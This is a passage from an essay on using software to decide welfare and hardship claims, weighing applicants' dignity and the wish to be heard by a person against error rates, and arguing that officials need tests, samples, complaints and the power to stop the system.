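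Such a system could also let her give her side of the story and change the result within minutes, which is more than the bail hearings offered. Whether this counts as being heard depends on whether she wants a correction or wants another person to know what happened to her. Software could grant hardship payments as well, but if it followed criteria set by the city, the city would have made the merciful decision when it wrote them. Someone would still have to consider a family whose hardship nobody had foreseen.

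The need for someone answerable grows when officials cannot judge individual results. They have to rely on tests, samples and complaints, and must be able to stop the system when these reveal problems. Dignity does not depend on the error rate, but respecting it by having a person decide puts applicants at greater risk when software makes fewer mistakes. If software wrongly refuses one in 1,000 eligible households and a caseworker wrongly refuses eight, an applicant who insists on the caseworker accepts eight times the risk of a wrongful refusal. Some people would make that choice, and a city could offer it if it published both error rates before they applied.
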